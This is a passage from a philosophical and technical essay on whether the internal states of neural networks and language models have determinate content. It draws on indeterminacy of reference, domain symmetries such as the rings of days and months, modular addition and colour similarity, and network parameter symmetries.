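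In Patel and Pavlick's colour experiment, the language model did about as well with systematically permuted colour names as with the true ones, so the relations it had learned did not favour the true pairing of names and colours over an isomorphic one. Yet some cite the experiment as evidence that language models already have the right relations and need only a few examples to line them up with the world.

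### Whether reference matters in its own right

Worrying about a cat is different from worrying about a cherry, so it seems strange to say that Putnam's two readings of "cat" differ only in notation. Robert Williams (2008), in *The price of inscrutability*, imagines holding up a red ball, jabbing a finger into it and saying "that red ball is shiny". On the view Davidson accepted, the words might just as well refer to the Taj Mahal. David Lewis thought we have more reason to believe that our language has a fairly determinate interpretation than to believe any premise that might show otherwise.

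Robert Williams doesn't think disbelief is enough reason to reject indeterminacy. Philosophers have defended other theories that most people find incredible, and a simple account of how language gets its meaning might be worth accepting even if it has an incredible consequence. A defender of indeterminacy can also keep the truism that "London" refers to London by treating it as a rule for using the word "refers", rather than as a description of a substantial connection between a word and a city.

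Another objection is that the argument for indeterminacy undermines itself. It usually starts with the intended interpretation of a language and permutes it to get a deviant one. If nothing makes an interpretation the intended one, the argument seems to have no starting point. Robert Williams shows that the argument doesn't need an intended interpretation. It needs only the assumption that at least one interpretation fits, without specifying which, and the general claim that whenever an interpretation fits, its permuted variants also fit.

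Robert Williams thinks the main problem with extreme indeterminacy of reference is its effect on reasoning. Under one permuted scheme, "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal, and under another it refers to the Great Wall of China. We can combine the two by using the first for everything people say before noon and the second for everything they say afterwards. Whole sentences still have their usual truth conditions at every moment, so the combined scheme fits as well as the original two. If only that kind of fit determines reference, then nothing determines whether a name keeps its reference from one moment to the next. But Williams argues that the inference "Annie is female; Jen is female; so Annie and Jen are female" is good reasoning only if the words keep their reference throughout. Since some inferences of this kind are definitely good, he rejects extreme indeterminacy.

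The argument carries over to networks, which also work in steps. Suppose a network represents at one layer that station *A* is closed and at a later layer that *A* is next to *B*, and combines these to conclude that *B* has a closed neighbour. A spliced assignment would change what *p* stands for between the layers. Each claim would still be accurate in the same situations as before, so the network's conclusions would be no less reliable. The objection therefore depends on Williams's premise that good reasoning requires constant reference, not just a reliable way of getting from truths to truths. That premise is plausible for a person who is entitled to trust an inference, but it is less clearly needed to explain why a network gets the right answer.

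All of this is compatible with some vagueness in reference. There may be no fact about exactly which rocks belong to Kilimanjaro, and Robert Williams sees no general reason to think the argument about reasoning applies to that kind of indeterminacy. A network's state for a mountain could also be vague about the mountain's boundary without being equally about a city.

### Egan's two kinds of content

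Egan takes a position between indifference and full realism, and applies it to computational systems. One example is David Marr's account of an early stage of vision, which describes a filter that takes light intensities across the retinal image and calculates how they change from point to point. The same filter would calculate the same function in an auditory system. Egan calls the numbers that the filter's inputs and outputs stand for their mathematical content. Their cognitive content consists of things in the world, such as light or the edges of objects. For Egan, a complete theory needs the mathematics and some facts about the normal environment. Cognitive content is an explanatory gloss that helps us see how the calculation contributes to vision.

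To show how the gloss can vary, Egan imagines a device called Visua, whose states correlate with the edges of objects on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical device correlate with shadows, and tracking shadows helps creatures there to see. A textbook for both planets might say that the device represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows.

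These glosses are rivals on the accuracy test. If a shadow on Earth sets off the state, the state is wrong if it represents edges but right if it represents edgedows. Egan can accept this, but adds in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that a state has accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss, which theorists choose partly to suit what they want to explain. On this view, someone explaining how a language model matches paints could say that its states represent colours, and someone explaining how it predicts text could say that they represent word use.

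*Troubles with mathematical contents* argues that mathematical content is not determinate, although any theory of content requires it to be. Egan's simplest example, a device that adds, shows why. If we can pair its states with numbers so that it adds them, we can also pair each state with twice that number and it will still add, because 2*n* + 2*m* = 2(*n* + *m*). Egan sees little point in asking which numbers the states really represent, since the mapping is meant to describe how the device's causes and effects are organised.

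That answer brings Egan close to Davidson, and Egan's 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation* also uses measurement as a model for ascribing beliefs. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit seems more arbitrary than choosing which belief to ascribe to someone. It would be odd, for example, if saying that a person believes it is raining picked out the state that causes uncontrollable laughter. Orlandi also argues that our failure to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on our interests.

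The main recent realist reply accepts Egan's standards and tries to meet them. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, uses a 2017 study in which Le Chang and Doris Tsao recorded from face-sensitive cells in macaques. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. Each cell multiplies the 50 numbers by its own 50 weights and adds up the results, so every cell calculates the same kind of function. Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Since the kind of function is the same, Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao must be telling the two types of cell apart by their content.

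Heemskerk also proposes that a state can represent only what the system can detect and later cells can respond to, a limit that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times a second for blue, but later cells always respond the same way to both rates. An experimenter could measure the difference, but the animal couldn't use it, so it is not part of what the neuron represents for the animal.

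Replying to Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies, who argue that neuroscientists cannot identify vehicles without first assigning them content, Egan's *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* counts the link between a state and an outside variable as part of the theory. But it calls the variable a determinant of content, not the content itself. Egan could say the same of the facial measurements in the face-cell example. Heemskerk's limit on what later cells can read is harder to dismiss, because it excludes many correlations regardless of researchers' interests. It does not exclude relabelling, though, because a relabelled fact holds exactly when the original does, so a cell that can read one can read the other. Heemskerk accepts some indeterminacy of this general sort and asks only that content be as determinate as other things scientists test for.

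Shea, replying to Egan about *Representation in Cognitive Science*, likewise appeals to causes. Suppose a cell in a rat's brain fires at a place in a maze that happens to have a black dot on the floor. Heading in a certain direction led to food because of where the rat was, not because of the dot. Shea argues that this favours saying the cell represents the place rather than the dot, whatever an observer wants to explain.

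Hacohen and Vishne agree with Egan because neuroscientists often find that one group of cells represents several things. In a 2013 experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues, monkeys watched coloured, moving dots, and the same cells in the prefrontal cortex carried information about both colour and motion. Hacohen and Vishne argue that only a researcher's choice of focus can make the group's state a representation of colour alone. But the two kinds of information lay along different directions in the space of the cells' activity. If we treat each direction as a separate vehicle, as researchers who study language models often do, each can have its own content without anyone choosing between them.

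### What the accuracy test takes for granted

To apply the accuracy test, we have to describe possible situations in our own words. We can do this without assuming the determinate reference that is in dispute, even if nothing determines what "*A*" refers to in our language. Each result is a whole sentence, such as "There is a possible situation in which *A* is next to *B* and *D* is not next to *C*." That sentence keeps its truth value if we reinterpret our language by a suitable permutation in every possible situation. The result is therefore the same on all these interpretations, and we don't have to know which of them is correct. We do have to assume that whole sentences have determinate truth conditions.

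We also have to specify the relations in each assignment. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, gives the example of the whole numbers and the fractions, which match one to one only if we ignore their order, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions but no whole number between 2 and 3. Unlike many printed maps, a network has no key that identifies which features matter, so we can compare the assignments we write down without knowing whether the network has either of them.

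It is also unclear what counts as a whole representation in a network. Languages have sentences, but a network might represent something with one active state, a pattern of activity or the arrangement of all its states. The choice affects the results, since reversing the railway line affected the claim that two particular stations are neighbours but not the complete map.

Finally, the test compares only accuracy. Someone who holds that thoughts about cats are not about cherries can accept every result and still insist that there is more to content than accuracy, so the disagreement over relabelled alternatives remains. Even Quine and Davidson, however, would have to treat colours and colour words as different contents. The remaining dispute in that case is whether any fact about the network selects one of them.

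## Domains that structure cannot tell from their mirror image

Suppose we have established that seven internal states of a network represent the days of the week, not the words for them, and that the relation they match is "is the day before or after". We may still not know which state stands for Monday. The week has symmetries of its own, so this ambiguity remains even with the domain and the relation fixed.

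### Counting the assignments

The ring of seasons had four equally good assignments because it had four automorphisms. Let *f* be an isomorphism from the states to the days. Applying an automorphism of the days after *f* gives an isomorphism from the states to the days, and different automorphisms give different isomorphisms. Every such isomorphism *g* can be obtained this way, because going back along *f* from the days to the states and then forward along *g* to the days is an automorphism, and applying it after *f* gives *g*. The number of equally good assignments is therefore exactly the number of automorphisms of the target.

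If adjacency is the only relation between the days of the week, an automorphism can send Monday to any of the seven days. Tuesday must then go to one of the two days next to it, which settles where the other five go. There are therefore 7 × 2 = 14 automorphisms: seven rotate the week and seven reverse it. If the relation is instead "is the day after", the reversals don't preserve it, and only the seven rotations remain. To single out one of these, we need an anchor, a link between one state and one day that doesn't depend on the pattern they share.

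| What the match has to preserve | Assignments left |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as long as it is one-to-one | 5,040 |
| Which days are adjacent | 14 |
| Which days are adjacent, plus one anchored day | 2 |
| Which days are adjacent, plus which two are the weekend | 2 |
| Which day follows which | 7 |
| Which day follows which, plus one anchored day | 1 |

An anchor without a direction leaves two assignments because we can reflect the week about the anchored day. If Monday is fixed, we can still swap Tuesday with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. Marking the weekend leaves a different reflection, which swaps Saturday with Sunday and keeps Wednesday in place. With no anchor, the months have 24 possible assignments if we know only which months are adjacent, and 12 if we also know the direction. Two anchors may not fix the direction of the months. If they are January and July,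 which are opposite each other, we can still swap February with December, March with November, and so on.

All of these are symmetries of the target. A network also has symmetries, since we can reorder its hidden units without changing its output, but those don't affect the count.

### Rings of days and months in language models

Language models arrange the days of the week in a ring. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped similar directions and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations from one group placed the seven days in order around a circle, and those from another did the same for the twelve months.

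They then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly.

For the interventions, Engels and colleagues trained a circular probe to map activations for day *n* of the week to the point (cos 2π*n*/7, sin 2π*n*/7) on a circle. To make the model treat "Monday" as "Thursday", they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as copying the whole layer from a prompt about Thursday.

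This is good causal evidence that position on the circle carries the identity of the day. But the starting point and direction came from the labels. If we numbered the days from Thursday, or backwards, the target points would rotate or flip. The best probe would rotate or flip with them and fit exactly as well, and the interventions would move the activations to the same places as before. A point on the circle is tied to Thursday by its connection to the word "Thursday" in the model's input and output, not by its place in the ring.

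*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports the shortest closed route through the average activations for the seven days of the week in three models. In every model, the route visited the days in calendar order. Seven points have 360 possible closed routes, so this is unlikely to be chance. But a closed route has no first stop and no direction, so without labels it doesn't rule out any of the 14 assignments of days to points in the table.

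The count would be infinite if the ring were continuous, because we could rotate it by any angle. Engels and colleagues found some support for continuity, since "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues measured shifts of at most 6.3° for times of day, against gaps of 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and phrases unrelated to time of day, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. When they moved an activation halfway to the next day, the hour that the model predicted for an event changed by barely a minute. They conclude that the ring consists of seven separate states, which makes the count 14.

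A ring with seven different gaps has no automorphism that moves anything, but the days themselves are evenly spaced, so the unequal gaps do not remove the week's symmetry. If the gaps match anything, it is more likely to be something about how people write about the days than a feature of the week itself.

A later study suggests that at least one model gets its starting point from ordinary counting. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating a circle. When they copied the internal sum from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". For offsets of up to two years, it got every question right when the answer fell within the same calendar year, but only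 55% right when the count went past December. The model's method therefore singles out January as the start of the year, whereas rotation would treat "four months after January" and "four months after November" alike.

The days of the week have no such agreed numbering. Feucht and colleagues first assumed that Monday was 1, but the sums they extracted were consistently 4 too high, as though Monday were 5. In another experiment, treating Saturday as 0 worked best. They admit that this is messy and that they don't know how the model numbers the days. We can't infer the numbering from the arithmetic, because shifting every day's number by the same amount shifts every sum by that amount, and the model can correct for the shift when it converts the sum back into a day.

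### Where an anchor could come from

How often two months occur together in text depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so a model trained on text can't use it to tell which month is which. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* gives the example of January and February, which occur together about as often as November and December. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) found that a perfectly symmetrical pattern accounts for 87% of the variation among pairs of months in Wikipedia text. They point out that we can match the months to positions in an abstract twelve-step cycle only after choosing one month as the base point.

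Other words could help identify which point on the ring is which month, since "ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" the other way round. So many words vary with the time of year that the ring survives even when researchers delete every co-occurrence of two months. But if we rotate these seasonal words along with the months, the whole pattern still fits. Identifying the months therefore requires relations that the rotation would disturb, such as the links between skiing, snow and low temperatures.

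Bach's chorales are a less familiar example. Storan and colleagues counted how often the 24 major and minor chords occur near one another in 371 of them. Moving every chord up or down by the same interval barely changes the pattern, and a version of the counts made perfectly symmetrical under such shifts accounts for 83.0% of the variation. Musical inversion turns the scale upside down and exchanges every major chord with a minor one. Requiring symmetry under inversion as well lowered the figure only to 82.2%. It would be hard to tell from these counts alone which chords were major, although most listeners can hear the difference at once. The counts ignored which chord came first, so including the order might help distinguish major from minor.

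### Addition with no fixed unit

Arithmetic on a clock has a different set of symmetries. In addition modulo 7, we subtract 7 whenever a sum reaches 7 or more, so 5 + 4 = 2. Now multiply every number by 3, again modulo 7:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times the number | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Multiplying every number by 3 modulo 7 turns 2 + 4 = 6 into 6 + 5 = 4, which is also correct. Multiplying by any fixed *k* preserves addition, just as we could double the numbers in Egan's adding device and its sums would still be correct. If the modulus *p* is prime and *k* is not 0, no two numbers map to the same number, so the map is an automorphism. Every automorphism has this form, because it must send 1 to some nonzero number *k*, then 2, which is 1 + 1, to 2*k*, and so on. Addition modulo *p* therefore has exactly *p* − 1 automorphisms.

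Rotations preserve the ring of days but not addition. Zero is the only number that gives itself when added to itself, so any map that preserves addition must leave it in place, and rotations move it. Most multiplications separate neighbours. For *p* greater than 3, the only one that moves anything and still keeps neighbours together is multiplication by *p* − 1, which sends each number to its negative and so gives the mirror image of the clock.

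In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that small transformers learn for addition modulo 113. The structure of addition allows 112 equally good ways to match the networks' internal states with numbers. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the networks use between three and eight frequencies, and for each one they place the inputs on a circle and add the angles. At frequency *k*, the number *n* lies *kn*/113 of a full turn from zero.

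With 7 numbers and a frequency of 3, the order round the circle is 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2. If we knew only that the circle performs addition, we could read the same points in order as 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and every sum would still be correct, because this reading just multiplies each number by 3. Using several frequencies doesn't remove this ambiguity, since we can multiply all of them by the same factor. The choice of algorithm doesn't remove it either. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks that combine the frequencies by something like a majority vote, but addition has the same 112 automorphisms however a network computes it.

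In practice, researchers know which state goes with which number because the network has labelled inputs and outputs. For example, it receives the tokens for 37 and 54, and training rewards it for producing the token for 91. The first layer links each token to a state, and the last layer links states back to tokens, so researchers can trace a state to the token "1".

The question is now what makes each token, rather than each state, stand for a particular number. The full addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. If we replace each number's token with the token for *k* times that number, in all the questions and answers, we get the same table with its entries in a different order. The token "1" therefore stands for 1 rather than 5 because the researchers gave it that name, not because of anything in the complete task. Once we know which token is 1, though, we can find the others by adding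 it to itself repeatedly.

A second operation would also be enough to determine which state represents which number, without names, if a network used the same states for both operations. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 113 and also on multiplication modulo 113. Multiplication alone has 48 automorphisms, but only the identity preserves both operations. A map that preserves addition multiplies every number by some nonzero *k*. Applying it to *a* and *b* multiplies their product by *k*², but a map that also preserved multiplication would have to multiply the product by *k*, and these agree only when *k* is 1.

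### Which way round a map goes

Geographical distances usually have no symmetries. London and Paris are about 340 km apart, Paris and Berlin about 880 km, and London and Berlin about 930 km. Because the three distances differ, only one way of matching three points with the three cities preserves them. With thousands of places, an automorphism that moves any of them is extremely unlikely, so distances can determine which point goes with which place.

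The distances between cities don't distinguish a map from its mirror image. On a map, a route from London to Paris to Berlin turns left at Paris. If we look at the map from the back, the route turns right, though every distance is the same and every city keeps its own point. No cities have changed places, so this isn't a symmetry alternative. Distances leave open whether the arrangement represents left and right at all. If it represents only distances, it is accurate from either side, and a traveller needs further information to know which way to turn.

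In a 1768 essay, Immanuel Kant called such pairs incongruent counterparts. His best-known example is a left and a right hand. The distance between any two parts of one hand equals the distance between the matching parts of the other, yet a left hand can't occupy the space that a right hand fills. Kant inferred that relations among the parts don't account for the difference, and that it must depend on how the hand relates to space as a whole. Philosophers still dispute his conclusion, but his observation about distances is correct.

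A left hand and a right hand can't coincide because they have only three dimensions to move in. We can turn a paper cut-out of a left hand into a right one by flipping it over, and with a fourth dimension we could do the same to a solid hand. Activation space has thousands of dimensions, so a flat map or a globe inside a network has a handedness only relative to something else, such as the weights that later layers use to read directions from it.

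A supervised probe gets its orientation from the labels it is trained on. If Gurnee and Tegmark had reversed the sign of every longitude in their training data, the best probe's longitude weights would have had the opposite sign, and R² would have been exactly the same. Their result is therefore no evidence that the model distinguishes east from west.

The same is true of a result about the night sky. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) tested seven models on 188 stars, constellations and other objects, using 25 prompts about what lies close to each object, such as "stargazers spot X right beside". They predicted each object's position with a regression fitted to the true positions of all the others. In every model but one, the predictions accounted for up to 65–85% of the variation, with typical errors as low as 12° to 21°. Many celestial globes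 show the constellations as if from outside, the mirror image of what we see from the ground. A regression fitted to those reversed positions would have scored just as well.

Storan and colleagues' theory predicts positions only up to a rotation or reflection, so they choose the best one before they measure the fit. To find out whether a model represents orientation, researchers would have to test relations that a mirror reverses, such as "is east of", and then intervene on the internal map to check that it affects the answers.

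### Matching colours without labels

In the seventeenth century, John Locke wondered whether a violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another. Both people would call the violet "violet", so nothing they said about single flowers would reveal the difference. If exchanging the colours also preserved every similarity among colours, comparing flowers wouldn't reveal it either. We can test whether human colour vision has such a symmetry.

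In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness to rate, from 0 to 7, how different two colours looked, using pairs drawn from 93 colours. They combined the ratings from groups of 128 people into tables of dissimilarities. Then they removed the colour names and tried to match one group's table with another's.

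They used a method called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport. Suppose a proposed matching pairs my colours *i* and *j* with your colours *k* and *l*. If the matching is good, the dissimilarity between *i* and *j* in my table should be close to the dissimilarity between *k* and *l* in yours. The method squares the difference between the two, adds up the results for all pairs, and looks for the matching with the smallest total:

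Σ (*D*<sub>*ij*</sub> − *D′*<sub>*kl*</sub>)² Γ<sub>*ik*</sub> Γ<sub>*jl*</sub>

Here *D* and *D′* are the two tables, and Γ<sub>*ik*</sub> is the weight the matching gives to pairing *i* with *k*. A colour can divide its weight among several partners. There are about 10<sup>144</sup> one-to-one matchings of 93 colours, so a computer can't try them all. The researchers started the search from 200 random positions and kept the best result, which may not be the best possible. They used the colour names only at the end, to count how many colours the method paired with themselves.

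An earlier study, *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023), compared people with two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers gave the models pairs of colours as numerical codes and asked for ratings on the same scale. In the table below, chance is about 1.1%. The correlations compare the rating tables with the names left on, and those in the first three rows come from one example pair of groups.

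| Tables compared | Correlation with names | Correct matches without names |
|---|---|---|
| Two typical groups | 0.88 | 51% |
| Two colour-blind groups | 0.91 | 57% |
| A typical and a colour-blind group | 0.66 | 3.8% |
| All typical observers and all colour-blind observers | 0.57 | 7.5% |
| All typical observers and GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| All typical observers and GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| All typical observers and CIELAB distances | 0.71 | 4.3% |

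CIELAB correlated better with human judgements than GPT-3.5 did but produced fewer correct matches, so a good correlation doesn't guarantee that structure alone can identify the colours. The result for GPT-4 is striking, but it concerns the model's answers. Kawakita and colleagues had no access to its activations and leave open whether its internal states have the same structure.

The comparison between typical groups is strong evidence against a symmetry that exchanges, say, reds with greens. If such a symmetry were exact, the exchanged matching would fit as well as the correct one, and we would expect the search to find it in about half of the 20 comparisons. Every comparison scored well above chance. We would expect this if colour space is asymmetric. For example, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so exchanging them would disturb other similarities.

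Matching the tables without the colour names can also detect a different sort of inversion. If some people's judgements gave red the role that green has in everyone else's, their table would match the usual one very well, but the method would pair their red with our green. Colour-blind people don't fit this description, because their judgements differ in structure from typical ones. Even the best matching between their table and the typical one was consistently worse than the matchings within each group.

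The 51% figure reflects how close the structure comes to having small symmetries. Among typical groups, the correct colour was one of the method's five strongest candidates 94% of the time, so most of the errors probably confuse similar shades. Exchanging two neighbouring blues changes the dissimilarities so little that noise in the ratings can hide the change. So even if a structure is rigid in theory, the data may not single out one assignment. A network would have the same problem if its best assignment fitted only slightly better than the next.

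No comparison of similarities could rule out a more radical inversion, in which another person's experiences are unlike any of mine but have the same pattern of similarities. That would be a separate-domain alternative. Kawakita and colleagues therefore treat a structural match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. They give the example of language models, whose colour judgements can match ours without showing that the models experience colour.

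The studies also don't compare individuals. Each person rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers had to combine people into groups. They estimate that matching two individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each. Masafumi Oizumi says in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025) that the team therefore can't draw conclusions about individual differences. If a few people in every group had inverted colours, averaging would have hidden them.

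## Symmetries of the network are a different matter

The symmetries of the week change which day a state stands for but leave the network unchanged. A network also has symmetries of its own. We can reorder its units or change the coordinates of its activations without changing its output for any input. A large network has an enormous number of these equivalent versions, but this doesn't imply that what its states represent is unsettled, because each state still represents the same thing after the change.

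### Swapping and rescaling two units

Take a small network that works out the cost of keeping a room comfortable. Its inputs are the temperature outdoors, *x*, and the temperature someone has chosen for the room, *y*. Between the inputs and the output it has two hidden units:

unit 1 = max(0, *y* − *x*)

unit 2 = max(0, *x* − *y*)

The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, turns negative numbers into 0. Unit 1 therefore gives the degrees of heating the room needs, and unit 2 the degrees of cooling. If heating costs £2 a degree and cooling costs £3, the output is 2 × unit 1 + 3 × unit 2. The table shows three versions of the network when it is 15° outdoors and the chosen temperature is 20°.

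| Version | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | max(0, *y* − *x*) | max(0, *x* − *y*) | 5, 0 | 2 × 5 + 3 × 0 = 10 |
| Units swapped | max(0, *x* − *y*) | max(0, *y* − *x*) | 0, 5 | 3 × 0 + 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Unit 1 rescaled by 10 | max(0, 10*y* − 10*x*) | max(0, *x* − *y*) | 50, 0 | 0.2 × 50 + 3 × 0 = 10 |

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter symmetry as a change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every input. Swapping two units in a layer is a symmetry if their incoming and outgoing connections move with them. This holds for any activation function that acts on each unit separately, so a layer of *d* units has *d*! equivalent orderings.

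Rescaling multiplies a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. This leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged because max(0, 10*z*) is ten times max(0, *z*). As *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains, it fails for functions such as tanh, which flattens out for large inputs. Tanh(1) is about 0.76, but tanh(10) is just under 1, not 7.6.

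### Rotating a transformer's coordinates

In a transformer, each layer adds its result to a token's running list of activations, called the residual stream. Suppose the stream contains (3, 4), and a later layer reads it with weights (2, 1), which gives 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. If we rotate both lists by a quarter turn, which sends (*a*, *b*) to (−*b*, *a*), the stream becomes (−4, 3), the weights become (−1, 2), and the result is still 10. The output of a whole transformer also stays the same if we rotate the stream and adjust all the weights that write to it or read from it to match. If we rotate the stream without adjusting the reading weights, the output changes, as *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms numerically.

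Transformers also normalise the stream before reading it. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the list by a measure of its length, which rotation doesn't change. For example, (3, 4) and its rotation (−4, 3) both have length 5. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) used this to prove that we can rotate an RMSNorm transformer in any way without changing its output. They then rotated the stream so that they could delete its least important directions. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 and preserved 99% of its performance.

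The proof needs an extra step because most models also multiply each normalised coordinate by a learned gain. If the second coordinate has a gain of 2, the example gives 3 × 2 + 8 × 1 = 14 before the quarter turn and 4 + 12 = 16 after it. If we multiply the gains into the reading weights before rotating, the weights become (2, 2) and both results are 14. Gains in a normalisation step after a layer's output also block the rotation, according to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026). LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so Ashkboos and colleagues first convert it to RMSNorm.

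Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, found that if the gains stay where they are and no two coordinates have the same gains, we can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. For a stream with *d* coordinates, that still leaves 2<sup>*d*</sup> × *d*! equivalent versions.

### Each state keeps its target

Let *f* be the assignment for the original heating network, so *f* sends unit 1 to heating and unit 2 to cooling. Let *g* be the swap, which moves unit 1 to position 2 and unit 2 to position 1. The assignment for the swapped network is *f* ∘ *g*⁻¹, which undoes the swap and then applies *f*. For position 2, *g*⁻¹ gives unit 1, which *f* sends to heating. The unit in position 2 is the old unit 1 with a new number, so it still responds to cold weather and adds £2 a degree to the cost.

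Rescaling and rotation work the same way. An activation of 50 in the rescaled unit stands for what 5 stood for before, and after the rotation (−4, 3) stands for what (3, 4) stood for. The argument also holds if *f* was not the only good assignment. If 14 assignments of days to states fit a network equally well, 14 also fit each rewritten version, one for each original.

An automorphism *h* of the target instead gives *h* ∘ *f*, which leaves the network's states unchanged but changes what at least one of them represents. It is a mistake, which we can call the coordinate fallacy, to infer this kind of indeterminacy from the freedom to rewrite the network.

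The notation makes the fallacy easier to commit. Suppose *g* moves each of the seven day states one place round the ring. If this only renumbers the states, each still stands for the same day. But if we apply *f* ∘ *g*⁻¹ without renumbering the states, the state that stood for Tuesday now stands for Monday. This is a real alternative, but it exists because the week has a symmetry, not because we can renumber states.

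Clear published examples of the fallacy are hard to find. Sweeney's wording comes close, calling the question "which neuron is this?" ill-posed until we choose coordinates. But Sweeney correctly concludes only that coordinate numbers mean nothing on their own. In four language models, Sweeney listed the ten coordinates that an attribution method ranked highest, then relabelled the stream. None of the ten numbers appeared on the new list, but undoing the relabelling recovered all ten.

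Sweeney also moved a small trained add-on from one version of a model to another. Accuracy was 94.5% originally and 94.4% after the move with the correct reordering and sign flips. With the correct reordering alone, it was 52.3%, no better than the model without the add-on.

### Comparing networks by distances

Two trained networks may have different numbers of units, so we often can't compare them unit by unit. In 2000 Laakso and Cottrell proposed comparing distances among activations instead. We give both networks the same inputs, measure the distance between every pair of activations within each network, and check whether the two tables of distances agree. Such a table "abstracts from the roles of individual neurons" (*Statistical inference on representational geometries*). Townsend (2023) extended the method to evaluate structural accounts of representation, including O'Brien and Opie's.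 Abdou and colleagues compared BERT with CIELAB in the same way, except that a domain replaced the second network.

Reordering or rotating the coordinates preserves every distance between activations, but rescaling does not. In the original network, a cold day that needs 5 degrees of heating has activations (5, 0), a cool day that needs 1 degree of heating has (1, 0), and a hot day that needs 4 degrees of cooling has (0, 4). The cool day is 4 from the cold day and about 4.1 from the hot one. Rescaling unit 1 by 10 changes those distances to 40 and about 10.8. Unit 1 still stands for heating and every output is the same, but the cool day is now much closer to the hot day than to the cold one.

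In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-unit ReLU networks to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Training produced six solutions in two families, and the similarity tables of the two families were almost uncorrelated. They then took a solution from one family and added units whose effects on the output were zero or cancelled out. This moved its similarity table towards the other family's without changing what the network computed. They also proved that, if the test inputs are few and varied enough, a wide enough network with one hidden layer can compute the same function while its similarity table correlates almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any table we choose.

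A match between activations and colours could therefore come from units that have no effect on the output. Theiss and colleagues also found that choosing the equivalent versions of a network with the smallest total squared weights can limit this problem. Under certain conditions, those versions share a single similarity table, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Many training methods penalise large weights, which should push networks towards these versions but doesn't guarantee that they reach them.

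### What equal outputs guarantee

We can also start with two networks that give the same outputs and ask how their internal states must be related. Theorems about this are called identifiability results. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves one that covers most language models. Such a model turns a text *x* into a final state *e*(*x*), a list of *n* numbers. It also has a list *w*(*t*) for each token *t*, and the probability that *t* comes next is proportional to exp(*w*(*t*) · *e*(*x*)), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose another model, with *e′* and *w′*, always gives the same probabilities.

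1. For any tokens *s* and *t*, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is (*w*(*s*) − *w*(*t*)) · *e*(*x*).
2. The models agree on every such ratio, so (*w*(*s*) − *w*(*t*)) · *e*(*x*) = (*w′*(*s*) − *w′*(*t*)) · *e′*(*x*).
3. Choose *n* pairs of tokens whose differences point in independent directions in both models, and make these differences the columns of two matrices, *L* and *L′*. Then *L*ᵀ*e*(*x*) = *L′*ᵀ*e′*(*x*).
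4. Both matrices are invertible, so *e′*(*x*) = *A* *e*(*x*), where *A* = (*L′*ᵀ)⁻¹*L*ᵀ is the same for every text.

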